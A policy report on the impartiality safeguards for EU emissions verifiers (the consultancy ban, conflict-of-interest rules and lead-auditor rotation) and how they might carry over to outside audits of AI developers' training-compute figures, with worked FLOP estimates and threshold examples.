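# Impartiality safeguards for emissions verifiers and their transfer to compute auditing

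## How emissions verification works and what a compute audit would check

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) puts a price on greenhouse gases from power stations, factories and airlines in Europe. Each year, a company in the system reports how many tonnes it emitted and gives up one allowance for each tonne. Allowances cost money, so the company saves money by reporting a lower figure. An outside firm, the verifier, has to check the report before it goes to the authorities. The company chooses and pays the verifier.

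To prevent bias in this arrangement, EU lawmakers have, among other safeguards, banned verifiers from selling advice to the same client and limited how long one person may lead the audit. AI developers now have to track the computing power used to train their models, because legal duties depend on it. No comparable system of outside checks exists for their figures, and emissions verification is a natural model for one. How much of it would carry over depends on what a verifier does throughout the year and what a compute auditor would have to check.

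### One emissions report through a year

Suppose a cement works emits 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), usually called the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR), sets the rules for checking its emissions report. Under the AVR, the company is the "operator". The rules may change soon, because the Commission proposed a revision of the emissions trading system on 17 July 2026, with a target of reaching agreement in the first quarter of 2027 (European Commission, 2026).

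The work starts with a monitoring plan. The operator writes down which meters measure its fuel, how it samples its limestone, which factors convert tonnes of material into tonnes of gas, and who moves each number from the meter to the final spreadsheet. A government regulator, the competent authority, has to approve the plan. According to an early explanatory guide, the European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), the plan is part of the permit without which the plant may not emit at all. Approval settles how to count before anyone has counted anything, so the verifier can spend most of its time on whether the operator did what the plan describes. (If an approved plan itself breaks the monitoring rules, the verifier still has to report that.)

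The operator then hires a verifier. The European Commission's quick guide for operators, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), recommends starting verification by September of the reporting year. Before signing, the verifier must check for conflicts of interest, confirm that its accreditation covers cement, and estimate how many hours the job will take. The contract must let the verifier charge for more hours if the data are messier than expected, because under a strictly fixed fee each extra question would reduce the verifier's profit.

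The verifier next works out where errors are likely and plans its tests accordingly. Some figures are error-prone in themselves, such as the carbon content of a fuel that varies between deliveries. Others are at risk because the operator's checks are weak. The verifier traces figures back to their primary source, recalculates them, compares them with outside records and asks about unusual jumps. It also visits the site to see the meters at work and to confirm that the plant's boundary is right and that no fuel or chimney is missing from the list.

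Verifiers aim for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that no material error remains in the emissions report. An error normally counts as material if it exceeds a threshold called the materiality level, which is 2 percent of reported emissions for plants above 500,000 tonnes a year and 5 percent for the rest. For the cement works, 2 percent is 12,000 tonnes, or €840,000 at an illustrative €70 per allowance. The verifier may treat a smaller error as material if the circumstances justify it. The operator must correct every error the verifier reports to it, so the threshold doesn't entitle it to under-report by 12,000 tonnes.

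Before the verifier issues its report, an independent reviewer goes through the whole file. The reviewer must have a lead auditor's competence and must not have done any of the work under review. The reviewer is independent only of the verification team, since the reviewer and the lead auditor both answer to the same firm.

The verification report ends in one of four opinions, which are that the emissions report is satisfactory, that it still contains material errors, that the verifier could not see enough evidence, or that departures from the monitoring plan leave too little clarity to judge. The operator submits the verification report and the emissions report to the competent authority by 31 March, or earlier in some countries. If the verifier does not find the emissions report satisfactory, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions, which in practice means a high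 one. The operator then surrenders its allowances by 30 September under the current directive.

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body that oversees verifiers, according to European Accreditation, the association to which these bodies belong. The accreditation body assesses a verifier before the verifier may issue any report, grants accreditation for at most five years, and returns every year to read a sample of files. It also runs witness audits, in which its assessors observe the verifier's staff at a client's site without taking part. To help it plan, verifiers must send it their list of upcoming jobs by 15 November. The accreditation body must suspend or restrict a verifier after a serious breach, and must withdraw accreditation if the verifier has intentionally given false information. It may not own shares in a verifier or sell verification or consultancy.

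### Why impartiality is at risk

Under the AVR, the verifier must work "in the public interest" and be independent of the operator and the competent authority. But the public is not a party to the contract. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, and can switch the next year to one accredited in any other EU country. Suppose the verifier of the cement works finds 15,000 missing tonnes. Its client loses about a million euros, while the verifier gains nothing and may find it harder to renew its contract. The benefit goes to competitors that pay for every tonne they emit and to people affected by climate change, none of whom will hear about the finding. The verifier's main incentive to report the missing tonnes is its accreditation, which it needs to stay in business.

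The European Commission's 2012 guide sorts the sources of bias into five threats to impartiality. The Commission repeats the list in *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2025), which covers a new trading system for road and heating fuels, and in *Guidance on CBAM Verification and Accreditation for Verifiers and National Accreditation Bodies* (2026), which is for verifiers who check the carbon content of imports.

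- Source of revenue: the verifier depends on the client's fee. A firm that earns half its income from one steel group can hardly afford to lose that group.
- Self-interest: the verifier or its staff stand to gain from the outcome, as when a team member owns shares in the operator.
- Self-review: the verifier checks its own work. A firm that had advised on the monitoring plan would be marking its own homework.
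- Familiarity: the auditor trusts people instead of evidence. After some years at one plant, a lead auditor takes the site manager's word for a meter reading and never asks for the calibration certificate.
- Intimidation: somebody leans on the verifier, openly or in secret. An operator might hint that all its plants will move to a rival firm unless a finding disappears.

The fee is the hardest of the five to deal with, because a firm can refuse consultancy work or make its staff sell their shares, but it can't do without clients. Accredia (2020), Italy's national accreditation body, observed that a body with few clients has a financial interest in keeping every one of them. Accredia was writing about certification bodies, but the same reasoning applies to emissions verifiers. Its response seems fairly relaxed, since it was willing to accept even a body with a single client, provided that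 the body managed the danger in its own risk analysis. Beyond that, it relied on closer surveillance and a look at the balance sheet.

Two kinds of impartiality are in play here. Impartiality in fact is a state of mind: the auditor decides on the evidence. Impartiality in appearance depends on circumstances, and an auditor has it if a reasonable outsider who knew of the auditor's ties would not expect them to bend the result. The Commission's definition covers both, because a risk counts if it "may reasonably be expected to compromise" the verifier's judgement, whether or not it ever does. ERM CVS, an assurance firm, makes the same distinction in its own policy, where it commits itself to being impartial and to "being perceived as impartial". (The policy goes on to name self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation as threats. The client's fee is not among them, though the list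 is open-ended and the omission may mean little.)

A verifier's actual impartiality can differ from its apparent impartiality. An auditor who worked for the operator last year might judge its report honestly but, by the Commission's account, still poses an unacceptable risk. A verifier with no ties to the operator might be lenient because it wants the contract again. Regulators can police ties, which leave records, but they cannot inspect a state of mind. Most of the safeguards therefore address apparent impartiality, in the hope that this will also make verifiers impartial in fact.

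### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Large models need so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros). Developers estimate the total from the model or from the machines that trained it, because no meter displays it.

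The estimate from the model uses a rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

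The estimate from the machines is:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieved. Suppose the same model trained for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation. Multiplying these figures gives a training total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

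The two results differ by 7 percent, which is good agreement for estimates of this kind, but they fall on opposite sides of 10²⁵, a threshold in European law. If utilisation were 39 percent instead of 40, the machine estimate would also fall just under the threshold.

An honest developer could easily make mistakes with either method. The formula requires the number of parameters active on each token, which in many current models is only some of the total. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Using all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the threshold. For the hardware method, a chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and some advertised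 speeds assume that the chip skips zeros, which it may not do in a training run.

### Which laws depend on the number

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

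California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act use the same threshold. The US federal government had a reporting rule at that level from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

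Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 obliges a developer to hire an outsider to check its compute figure.

### What an auditor would need to see

A compute audit is an outside check of a developer's statement about how much computing power it used. It does not assess whether the model is safe. The auditor would recalculate the figure from records, much as an emissions verifier recalculates tonnes emitted from meter readings and invoices.

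An auditor would start with the developer's chip inventory, using purchase records, serial numbers and rental contracts with cloud companies. These put an upper limit on how much computation the developer could have done. The scheduling software's job logs record which program ran on which chips and for how long, so the auditor can use them to narrow that limit to a particular training run. But the developer controls its logs, so the auditor also needs records from somebody else.

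Power and billing records serve that purpose. The 30-day run above used 7.2 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the cloud company's invoice should come to about $14 million. If each chip draws around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run should use about 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. When a developer has a reason to underreport its compute, an auditor will worry most about bills that are too high for the reported run. A bill for 15 gigawatt-hours would leave a third of the electricity unexplained. The excess might be innocent, since chips that answer customers' questions also draw power, and a utility bill doesn't separate that use from training.

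The hardest part of a compute audit is probably finding runs left out of the total. Suppose the developer of the 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model had first used an older model, with 400 billion parameters, to write a trillion tokens of practice text. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, so the practice text took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission counts this kind of compute in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An auditor who saw only the logs of the main run would miss it, along with any run on rented chips in another country or an abandoned run whose half-trained model became the starting point for this one. Emissions verifiers have the same problem when they walk around a plant looking for unreported chimneys, though chimneys are easier to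 spot than unreported runs.

### How far the comparison holds

A compute audit would resemble emissions verification. In both cases, a company reports a physical quantity that it knows far better than anyone else does, calculates it by multiplying a few measured factors, and avoids a legal burden if the figure is lower. Most of a verifier's techniques, such as tracing data to its source and checking it against third-party bills, would work on compute with little change.

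A plant must surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so a 5 percent error matters about equally to any two plants of the same size. An error in a compute figure matters only near a threshold. Leading developers passed 10²⁵ FLOP long ago (the research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵), so a 5 percent error doesn't change their status under the AI Act. For a developer reporting 0.97 × 10²⁵, the same error could hide the fact that it has crossed the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, a much looser tolerance than the 2 or 5 percent for emissions. A sensible tolerance for compute would probably tighten as the figure approached the threshold.

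The comparison is weaker for the auditors themselves. Verifiers in the EU ETS can draw income from thousands of plants, while a compute auditor would have perhaps a dozen or two possible clients, close to the case that worried Accredia. Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle. Cement chemistry is in textbooks, but a compute auditor would need parameter and token counts, which many leading developers do not publish. Verifiers already have a duty of confidentiality under the AVR, but a training recipe is worth much more than what a cement auditor could disclose to a rival plant.

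No authority approves in advance how an AI developer will count its compute, so an auditor would have to judge the method as well as the result. One EU scheme, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), has the same gap. It charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement at plants outside the EU. Under CBAM, the verifier also assesses the monitoring plan, which sets out how a plant will measure its emissions, according to the European Commission's 2026 guidance. This lets the scheme work without a local regulator, but it gives the verifier more discretion, and a verifier that passed a weak plan one year has a motive to overlook its faults the next.

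Aviation has a way to rely less on the verifier's judgement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) sets rules for verifying airlines' reports on their climate effects other than carbon dioxide. A report counts as verified if the Commission's own tracking software, or a tool it has approved, fills it in and the airline alters none of the input data. An airline that enters its own data needs a verifier. The nearest equivalent for compute would be usage records that a cloud company sends straight to the regulator, but a developer that owns its data centres has no third party to keep those records.

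## The European ban on consultancy and the rules on conflicts of interest

Article 43 of the AVR, the European Commission's regulation on verification, contains the EU's impartiality rules for emissions verifiers. Its central rule bars a firm from verifying emissions that it helped a company measure or report. The article also restricts who may own a verifier, what ties it may have with its clients, and which work it may outsource. Most of these rules would make sense for compute audits, though compute raises some cases the drafters had no reason to consider.

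### Ownership and other ties

Under the first paragraph, a verifier may not be an operator, own one or belong to one. The rule covers every part of the verifier's legal entity. A chemical company could not open an audit department and verify emissions reports, even if the department never dealt with the company's factories. A verifier must also be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances, since these bodies gain or lose money when reported emissions move the allowance price.

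In its guidance for CBAM, the EU's carbon charge on imports, the European Commission gives the example of a steel group that buys 30 percent of a verifier. The ban on ownership doesn't apply, because the group doesn't legally own the verifier. But the rules also forbid any relations that could affect the verifier's independence, so the Commission can still consider the stake an unacceptable risk, and it does. Article 43 gives no percentage below which a stake is safe, so a verifier with a 5 percent shareholder among its clients would have to make its own case to the accreditation body.

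The fourth paragraph lists further ties between a verifier and an operator that create a conflict of interest: common ownership, governance, management or staff, shared resources, common finances, and common contracts or marketing. Examples would be a finance director who sits on both boards and a laboratory that both companies pay for. The list joins its items with "and", which could suggest that a conflict exists only when all of them are present. That reading would make the rule almost useless, and the Commission seems not to share it, since its CBAM guidance mentions common ownership and common resources as alternatives.

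### The two services that always create a conflict

The third paragraph, which contains the consultancy ban, requires a verifier to turn down any job that poses an unacceptable risk to its impartiality. Two services always count as such a risk.

- Consulting on the monitoring and reporting process: this covers any part of the process described in the monitoring plan. Article 43 specifically mentions developing the monitoring method, drafting the plan and drafting the emissions report.
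- Technical assistance with the monitoring system: this covers developing or maintaining the system that the operator uses to monitor and report its emissions.

Article 43 bars a firm from verifying a cement works' emissions if it chose the works' method for measuring coal, even if the job was small and the advice was good. The ban also covers a firm that only has a support contract for the database that stores the meter readings, because that firm would have to report its own failure if a software update had lost a week of data.

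Helping a client apply a method the verifier did not design is also consultancy. In the new emissions trading system for road and heating fuels, suppliers may measure their fuel with methods taken from tax law. The European Commission counts a verifier's advice on how to apply those methods as a conflict of interest.

Some advice falls outside both categories, such as helping the cement works reduce noise, which does not involve its emissions figures. But the two services are only examples of unacceptable risks, so the verifier still has to consider what else it has done for the client. Binding instructions from European Accreditation (EA, 2022) require accreditation bodies to treat it as a high threat to impartiality if a verifier employs verification staff who gave the client consultancy, engineering or any technical assistance. Where the earlier work did not support the emissions figures,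 the verifier may still take the job if it assesses the risk, puts controls in place and documents its reasons case by case, so a firm that advised on noise could probably still verify the cement works' emissions.

### Related firms and outsourcing

The consultancy ban applies to the whole legal entity, however large. If a firm's Madrid office writes the monitoring plan for a Polish plant, its Warsaw office can't verify the plant's emissions, even if staff at the two offices have never been in contact.

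A verifier can't avoid the rule by moving its consultants into a sister company. A conflict also arises if the operator took advice from another organisation whose ties to the verifier threaten the verifier's impartiality. The relevant ties are those listed above, plus sales commissions and other rewards for bringing in new clients. Suppose an unrelated consultancy writes monitoring plans, and a verifier pays it €2,000 for each client it refers. The verifier would then be checking the work of a business it relies on for customers, and a harsh report could lead to fewer referrals.

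The Commission's recommended safeguards include a clear separation between the parts of a business that sell advice and the parts that sell assurance. This separation does not allow a firm to provide a banned service to a client it verifies, because the ban covers every part of the entity. It helps when a firm advises one company and verifies another, or when its advice to a client is unrelated to emissions.

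Article 43 also limits outsourcing, since a verifier could otherwise send sensitive work to a firm with worse conflicts than its own. The verifier must itself conclude the contract with the operator, carry out the independent review and issue the verification report. An amendment of December 2020 added the contract to this list. The verifier may outsource other tasks if the operator agrees and the outside firm can show independent evidence of its competence and impartiality, but the verifier remains responsible for the whole report.

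Hiring an individual who works under the verifier's direction doesn't count as outsourcing, so one person can run an accredited verifier by hiring a second qualified person for the independent review. In a 2012 note, the European Commission allowed the hired reviewer to also oversee the sole owner's impartiality, as long as this did not compromise the review. That seems a weak safeguard, because the owner chooses and pays their own overseer, just as an operator chooses and pays its verifier.

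### Who declares conflicts and who checks them

The system relies heavily on people reporting their own conflicts. Individual contractors must sign an agreement to follow the verifier's procedures and confirm that they have no conflict of interest in the work. According to the European Commission, they must also agree to report any conflict that arises later. Under ISO 14065, the international standard for bodies that verify environmental information, the verifier must instruct employees and contractors to reveal anything that might threaten its impartiality. The Commission says they should do this before joining a job, so that the verifier can leave them off the team.

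Besides making its own check before signing, the verifier has to keep records on the impartiality of its staff. EA requires verifiers to keep their records for at least ten years after the yearly verification ends, even if the client has switched to another verifier. During regular surveillance, the accreditation body checks the impartiality of the staff and the safeguards the verifier has used. It can, for example, compare a declaration with an auditor's CV, but it will have trouble finding a consulting job that the auditor never mentioned.

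The operator's regulator does not clear each engagement in advance. Articles 8 and 43 of the AVR, which govern whether a verifier may accept a job, leave the decision to the verifier. The European Commission did require prior approval elsewhere in the same regulation. Except at plants with low emissions, a verifier that wants to skip a site visit needs the competent authority's consent, and so does one that wants to replace a visit with a video call during an emergency. The authority can therefore veto an auditor's decision to stay at home, but it has no such veto over an auditor who used to advise the plant. (In California, by contrast, the regulator reviews conflicts before the work starts.)

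This arrangement saves time. Thousands of reports fall due at about the same time, and a regulator that had to approve every pairing of operator and verifier could easily delay them. But a conflict may be discovered only after the verifier has issued its report, or never. Saving time is a weak argument against prior approval for compute audits, because there are so few developers to audit that a regulator could read every conflict declaration in a few days.

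### The two-year distance and the impartiality committee

Article 43 sets no waiting period for people who move from consultancy into verification. The Commission recommends at least two years in its guidance, which is not legally binding. In the CBAM version, it advises verifiers to keep people who have advised an operator off the team that verifies that operator for a clearly defined period of at least two years, and to keep new staff who have consulted on monitoring and reporting out of verification for at least two years. Read literally, the second recommendation would keep former consultants from verifying even plants they had never worked for, which may be stricter than the Commission intended.

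Two years away from a client probably reduces the risk of familiarity a good deal, since friendships cool and staff change, but it reduces the risk of self-review much less. Suppose a consultant wrote a cement works' monitoring plan in 2023, joined a verifier the same year, and became eligible to verify the works in 2026. If the works still used the plan, she would be checking her own work however long she had waited. A better test is whether the operator still relies on what the person made. The Commission comes close to this test in another of its examples, where the lead auditor used to work for the consultancy that installed the plant's monitoring system. It sets no time limit on that conflict.

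Article 43(6) requires a verifier to have a process for staying impartial, including a mechanism to safeguard its impartiality. EA describes a committee as a common way to do this, and a verifier that uses something else has to justify it. The Commission also accepts an independent person or the firm's non-executive directors. Whoever does the job should be competent and impartial, have access to enough information, understand the task and report the findings clearly.

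Such a committee can examine matters that no individual's declaration would reveal. The European Commission says a verifier's impartiality process must include evaluating its finances and sources of income. A committee might notice that one steel group pays 40 percent of the firm's fees, or that the firm reports fewer errors at its largest clients than at its smallest. However, the firm sets up the committee and can presumably replace its members, so the committee will be most useful in firms that already want to know about such problems.

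Since the 2020 amendment, a verifier that returns to the same operator must consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures to reduce it. A separate rule limits a lead auditor to five years in a row at one plant, but the amendment does not specify any other measures. A verifier could change other members of the team, give the independent reviewer more time or have another office audit the file.

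### Three borderline cases

Suppose the verifier of the cement works discovers that the plant used an outdated carbon factor for its coal from March to May, which left 9,000 tonnes out of the report. The verifier may explain the finding to the site manager, and to some extent it has to. Under Article 30 of the AVR, a verifier that sees room for improvement in the operator's procedures, controls or monitoring must put recommendations in its report. The verifier can point to the wrong cells, state the size of the error and recommend that a second person check the factors every quarter.

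EA's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020), a document on product certification, helps to locate the point at which a recommendation becomes consultancy. It allows a certifier to analyse why a client's product failed, but the certifier's technicians must commit themselves to not recommending a solution. Emissions verifiers can't follow that rule exactly, because Article 30 obliges them to make recommendations. The cement works' verifier should still go no further than recommending a second check, and leave the operator to write the procedure for it. Even this involves a little self-review, because the verifier has to return the next year and assess how the operator carried out the recommendation.

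The site manager then asks the verifier to correct the spreadsheet and send it back. The verifier must refuse, because drafting the operator's report is one of the banned services. It is less clear whether the verifier may give the manager the right total. The verifier has probably worked one out while testing the figure, and can hardly report the size of the error without revealing the total. Since nobody would have checked a number copied from the verifier, the safest course is for the operator to recalculate the total from the coal invoices and for the verifier to check the new figure against them.

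The same reasoning applies to sampling. EA does not allow a certifier to write a personalised sampling strategy for a client if the client needs one to meet the requirements. The cement works' method for sampling limestone is part of its monitoring plan, so its verifier shouldn't design the method, even if the existing one is poor.

In the third case, the verifier hires the cement works' former monitoring manager. Article 43 does not forbid this. But she wrote the monitoring plan and knows everyone at the plant, so she can't join the team that verifies the plant or act as its independent reviewer. The European Commission's examples of conflicts leave some doubt about how long she should be excluded. Its guidance on road and heating fuels mentions a team member who worked for the client in the last year, while the newer CBAM guidance mentions one who worked there before, with no time limit.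 Two years would match the advice for consultants, and she should stay away longer if her plan is still in use.

A verifier that hires someone from a cement works can probably keep the plant as a client if it uses other staff for the verification and records its reasons. This no longer holds if she continues to work for the plant one day a week, because the two companies would then have common personnel. A lead auditor who hopes to become the plant's next monitoring manager also has a reason to be lenient, and Article 43 has no specific rule about taking a job with a client. The general ban on using staff with a potential conflict would apply, but only if the auditor mentioned the job or somebody found out about it.

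### Applying the ban to compute

A firm that designs a developer's method for counting FLOP should not audit the resulting figure. Designing that method is equivalent to developing the monitoring method for an emitter, and the case for a ban is stronger than it is for emissions. A public official looks at a consultant's monitoring plan before approving it, but no independent outsider would examine a counting method designed by the auditor.

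An auditor could still help to write a public counting standard. EA allows certifiers to develop professional rules if the interested parties take part, the results are public and the rules apply equally to everyone. Such a standard might favour the clients of the firms that helped to draft it, but competitors and regulators could read it and object. Helping a particular developer apply the standard to its training run would resemble the advice on fuel-tax methods, which the Commission counts as a conflict even though the methods are public.

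Logging software falls under the ban on technical assistance, so a firm that builds or maintains the software recording a developer's training jobs should not audit that developer. This applies even if the firm sells the same product to every developer. EA bars a certifier from certifying products that depend on its own patent or licence, and from earning revenue from the products it certifies. A free, published logging tool would remove the financial interest, but its makers would still be reluctant to discover that it had missed a run.

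Cloud companies could provide useful evidence for an audit but would not be suitable auditors, because a subsidiary carrying out the audit would be checking invoices that its parent had sent to a customer.

Advice on staying below a threshold is harder to place in the European categories. The model in the previous section used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main run, and its practice text brought the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵. A consultant trying to get the developer below 10²⁵ could offer two kinds of advice.

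The first is to leave out the practice text, which lowers the reported figure to 9.6 × 10²⁴. This is advice about the counting method, so the consultant's firm could not audit the figure under a rule like Article 43. It is also bad advice, because the Commission counts such text. The second is to train on 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion. The main run then needs 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total, including the practice text, is 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. This is engineering advice. Its closest equivalent in emissions trading is advice on burning less coal, which a verifier might be able to justify as unrelated to the figures.

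For compute, a firm that has given a developer either kind of advice should not be allowed to audit that developer. The second plan leaves a margin of only 2 percent. If the firm later audited the model and found a forgotten run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the total would rise to 1.01 × 10²⁵, and the firm would have to tell its client that the plan it had recommended had failed. The developer would take on a whole set of legal duties and might reasonably blame the adviser, whereas a cement works that misses its target by the same 1 percent only has to buy a few more allowances. A compute rule should therefore cover any advice whose success depends on which side of the threshold the audited figure falls.

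Other services raise fewer difficulties. The table takes several from EA's list for product certifiers and adds a possible equivalent for compute.

| Service | EA's answer for product certifiers | Possible equivalent for compute auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed if generic and from a public list, without case studies from the client | A public course on counting FLOP, but no workshop on one developer's logs |
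| Templates | Allowed if generic and public, without the content filled in | A blank worksheet for reporting compute |
| Tests during the design phase | Allowed if done by staff outside the assessment, who may not recommend solutions | A trial of the logging system before training starts, reporting only what it missed |
| Internal audit | Forbidden for current clients; other companies must wait at least two years before the same firm certifies them | Doing a developer's internal compute check |
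| Research for the whole sector | Allowed if the results are public | A published study of how much of their peak speed chips reach in training |

The trial of the logging system may be the most valuable of these. An emissions verifier can often reconstruct a missing meter reading from fuel invoices, but a developer that failed to log a training run may have no good way to recover the details. A trial would reveal the gap early enough for the developer or another firm to fix it.

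### Whether the ban excludes the best experts

One objection to the ban is that it excludes the people who know the systems best from auditing them. The engineer who built a developer's logging software knows which jobs it misses and which numbers it rounds. An outside auditor may need weeks to learn this and may never learn all of it. The objection is stronger for compute auditing than for cement verification, because developers keep much of their work secret and few outsiders have managed a very large training run.

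Under the ban, the auditor can still talk to that engineer. She can explain the system, hand over its documentation and answer questions, as a plant's own staff do during a site visit, but she can't decide whether the result is good enough. The auditor most needs to know about the system's faults, and the engineer has a reason to play down any that she caused.

Under the AVR, every auditor who remains eligible must also have knowledge and experience of monitoring in the relevant industry, and the lead auditor can bring in technical experts for particular questions. These experts must be free of conflicts too, but a conflict concerns a particular client, so somebody who built the monitoring system at one cement works can serve as an expert at another, subject to the Commission's caution about recent consultants. This should work for compute as well, at least in part, because developers often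 use the same chips and similar scheduling software.

The developer still has to pay one firm to build the system and another to understand it, and the second firm will make some mistakes the first would not have made. Good files reduce the knowledge lost when one auditor takes over from another. The European Commission recommends that verifiers train more auditors in complex sectors where capacity is low, which is sensible but takes years.

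The seriousness of the objection depends on how wide the ban is. The AVR bans only advice to the client whose report the firm verifies. EA is stricter with product certifiers, which may not provide technical solutions or compliance help to any manufacturer in their field, even one they don't certify, because they would then have an interest in how its competitors fared. Applied to compute, that rule would stop a firm that built one developer's logging system from auditing any of that developer's rivals. Because so few firms are qualified, it could exclude most of them.

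Barring auditors only from advising the developers they audit would keep more experts available, but two firms could each advise the developer that the other audits, and each would have a reason to go easy on the other's work. Such swaps would be easy to arrange among a dozen developers, whereas it would be hard to arrange enough of them to matter among thousands of industrial plants. With so few developers, however, a regulator could also spot a swap easily. The narrower ban, with an explicit prohibition on swaps, is probably the better choice for compute.

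## European limits on how long one lead auditor may serve

To reduce the risk of familiarity, the AVR limits how long a lead auditor may keep verifying the same plant or airline before taking a three-year break. But a verifier can avoid that break by giving the lead auditor a single year off from that client.

### How the limit developed

The 2012 regulation that preceded the AVR already banned consultancy and restricted ownership, in an article headed *Impartiality and independence*. But it did not limit how long a lead auditor could serve, so one person could verify the same plant for a whole career.

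The AVR introduced the first limit in 2018, for airlines only. Under Article 43(7), a lead auditor who has carried out six annual verifications for an airline must then take a three-year break from verifying for it. According to the European Commission, the limit was introduced to comply with the standards of CORSIA, the UN's scheme for offsetting emissions from international flights. An auditor who led every verification from the 2019 data onwards reached the limit with the 2024 data.

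In December 2020, the Commission added a limit for installations, the legal term for plants. Under Article 43(8), a lead auditor who verifies an installation for five consecutive years must then take three consecutive years off. Besides emissions reports, the count includes the production reports that many plants submit to receive free allowances. (The UK's version of the European Commission's regulation has the limit for airlines but not the one for installations.)

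The amendment counts verifications "starting after 1 January 2021". The European Commission's *Akrediteerimis- ja tõendamismäärus* (2025), the Estonian edition of its main guidance on the AVR, starts the count with the 2021 data, although the amendment's wording could also have included the 2020 data, which verifiers were still checking in early 2021. The following timeline applies to a lead auditor who has served at one plant since the verification of the 2021 data.

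| Year of the data | Report due by | Position of the lead auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 March 2022 | First year of service |
| 2022–2024 | 31 March 2023–2025 | Second to fourth years |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Fifth year, after which the break is compulsory |
| 2026 | 31 March 2027 | First year of the break, with another lead auditor in charge |
| 2027–2028 | 31 March 2028–2029 | Second and third years of the break |
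| 2029 | 31 March 2030 | May return |

Lead auditors at installations must therefore take the first mandatory breaks during the verification of the 2026 data, which verifiers have to finish by the end of March 2027. Because the count began in the same year for everyone, all lead auditors who have stayed at one plant since 2021 must leave it at the same time.

The same limit of five years on and three off applies in ETS2, the new trading system for road and heating fuels, and in CBAM, the carbon charge on imports. The European Commission starts the count with the 2026 data in ETS2, and its CBAM guidance uses the same year. A lead auditor who serves from the start must hand over for the 2031 data and may return for the 2034 data. One who takes over the audit of a European cement works this winter and stays for five years will also have to leave before the 2031 data. Verifiers that work in all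 three systems could then need many replacements in one season unless they rotate some people early.

### The lead auditor leaves but the firm stays

The limit in Article 43(8) applies to the individual lead auditor, so a verifier can keep a client indefinitely by changing lead auditors. If a lead auditor moves to another verifier and takes the client along, the years already served presumably still count. California also requires the whole firm to rotate.

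At industrial sites, the count is also separate for each plant. Suppose a company owns four cement works and its verifier has four lead auditors. The auditors could rotate through the works, spending five years at each, and comply with the rule for 20 years while the company's head of emissions reporting dealt with the same four people. The AVR's general duty to reduce the risks of repeat work partly addresses this. It applies whenever a verifier returns to the same operator, even at a different plant, but the verifier chooses the measures.

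Ordinary members of the verification team have no fixed limit. An auditor could visit a plant for five years, qualify as a lead auditor and then lead the team for another five. The European Commission prefers a new lead auditor who has never verified or reviewed the plant, but accepts that this isn't always possible. It leaves the rotation of other staff to each verifier's internal procedures.

During the break, a lead auditor must stop "providing verification services" to the plant, so he can't stay on the team in a junior role. This is easier to police than most conflicts of interest because each verification report names the lead auditor, and an accreditation body can compare six years of reports to see whether the name changed.

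### Four years on and one year off

In 2025, a national accreditation body asked a verifier for the names of its past and planned lead auditors at each installation up to 2031. Under the verifier's plan, from 2026 onwards a lead auditor would serve four years, hand over to a colleague for one year, and then repeat the cycle, never reaching five consecutive years.

A verifier that changes its lead auditor sooner than the law requires can have the same person in charge for more of the time. A lead auditor who serves five years and takes three off leads five verifications out of eight, or 62.5 percent. Under the verifier's plan, the share is four out of five, or 80 percent.

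The accreditation body asked whether it could require a longer break and suggested two possible minimums. The first was that other people should lead at least 37.5 percent of the verifications, the same share as under a rule of five years on and three off. An auditor who had served four years would then need 2.4 years off (4 × 3/5), but the plan offered only one year. The second was a three-year break after any period as lead auditor, however short.

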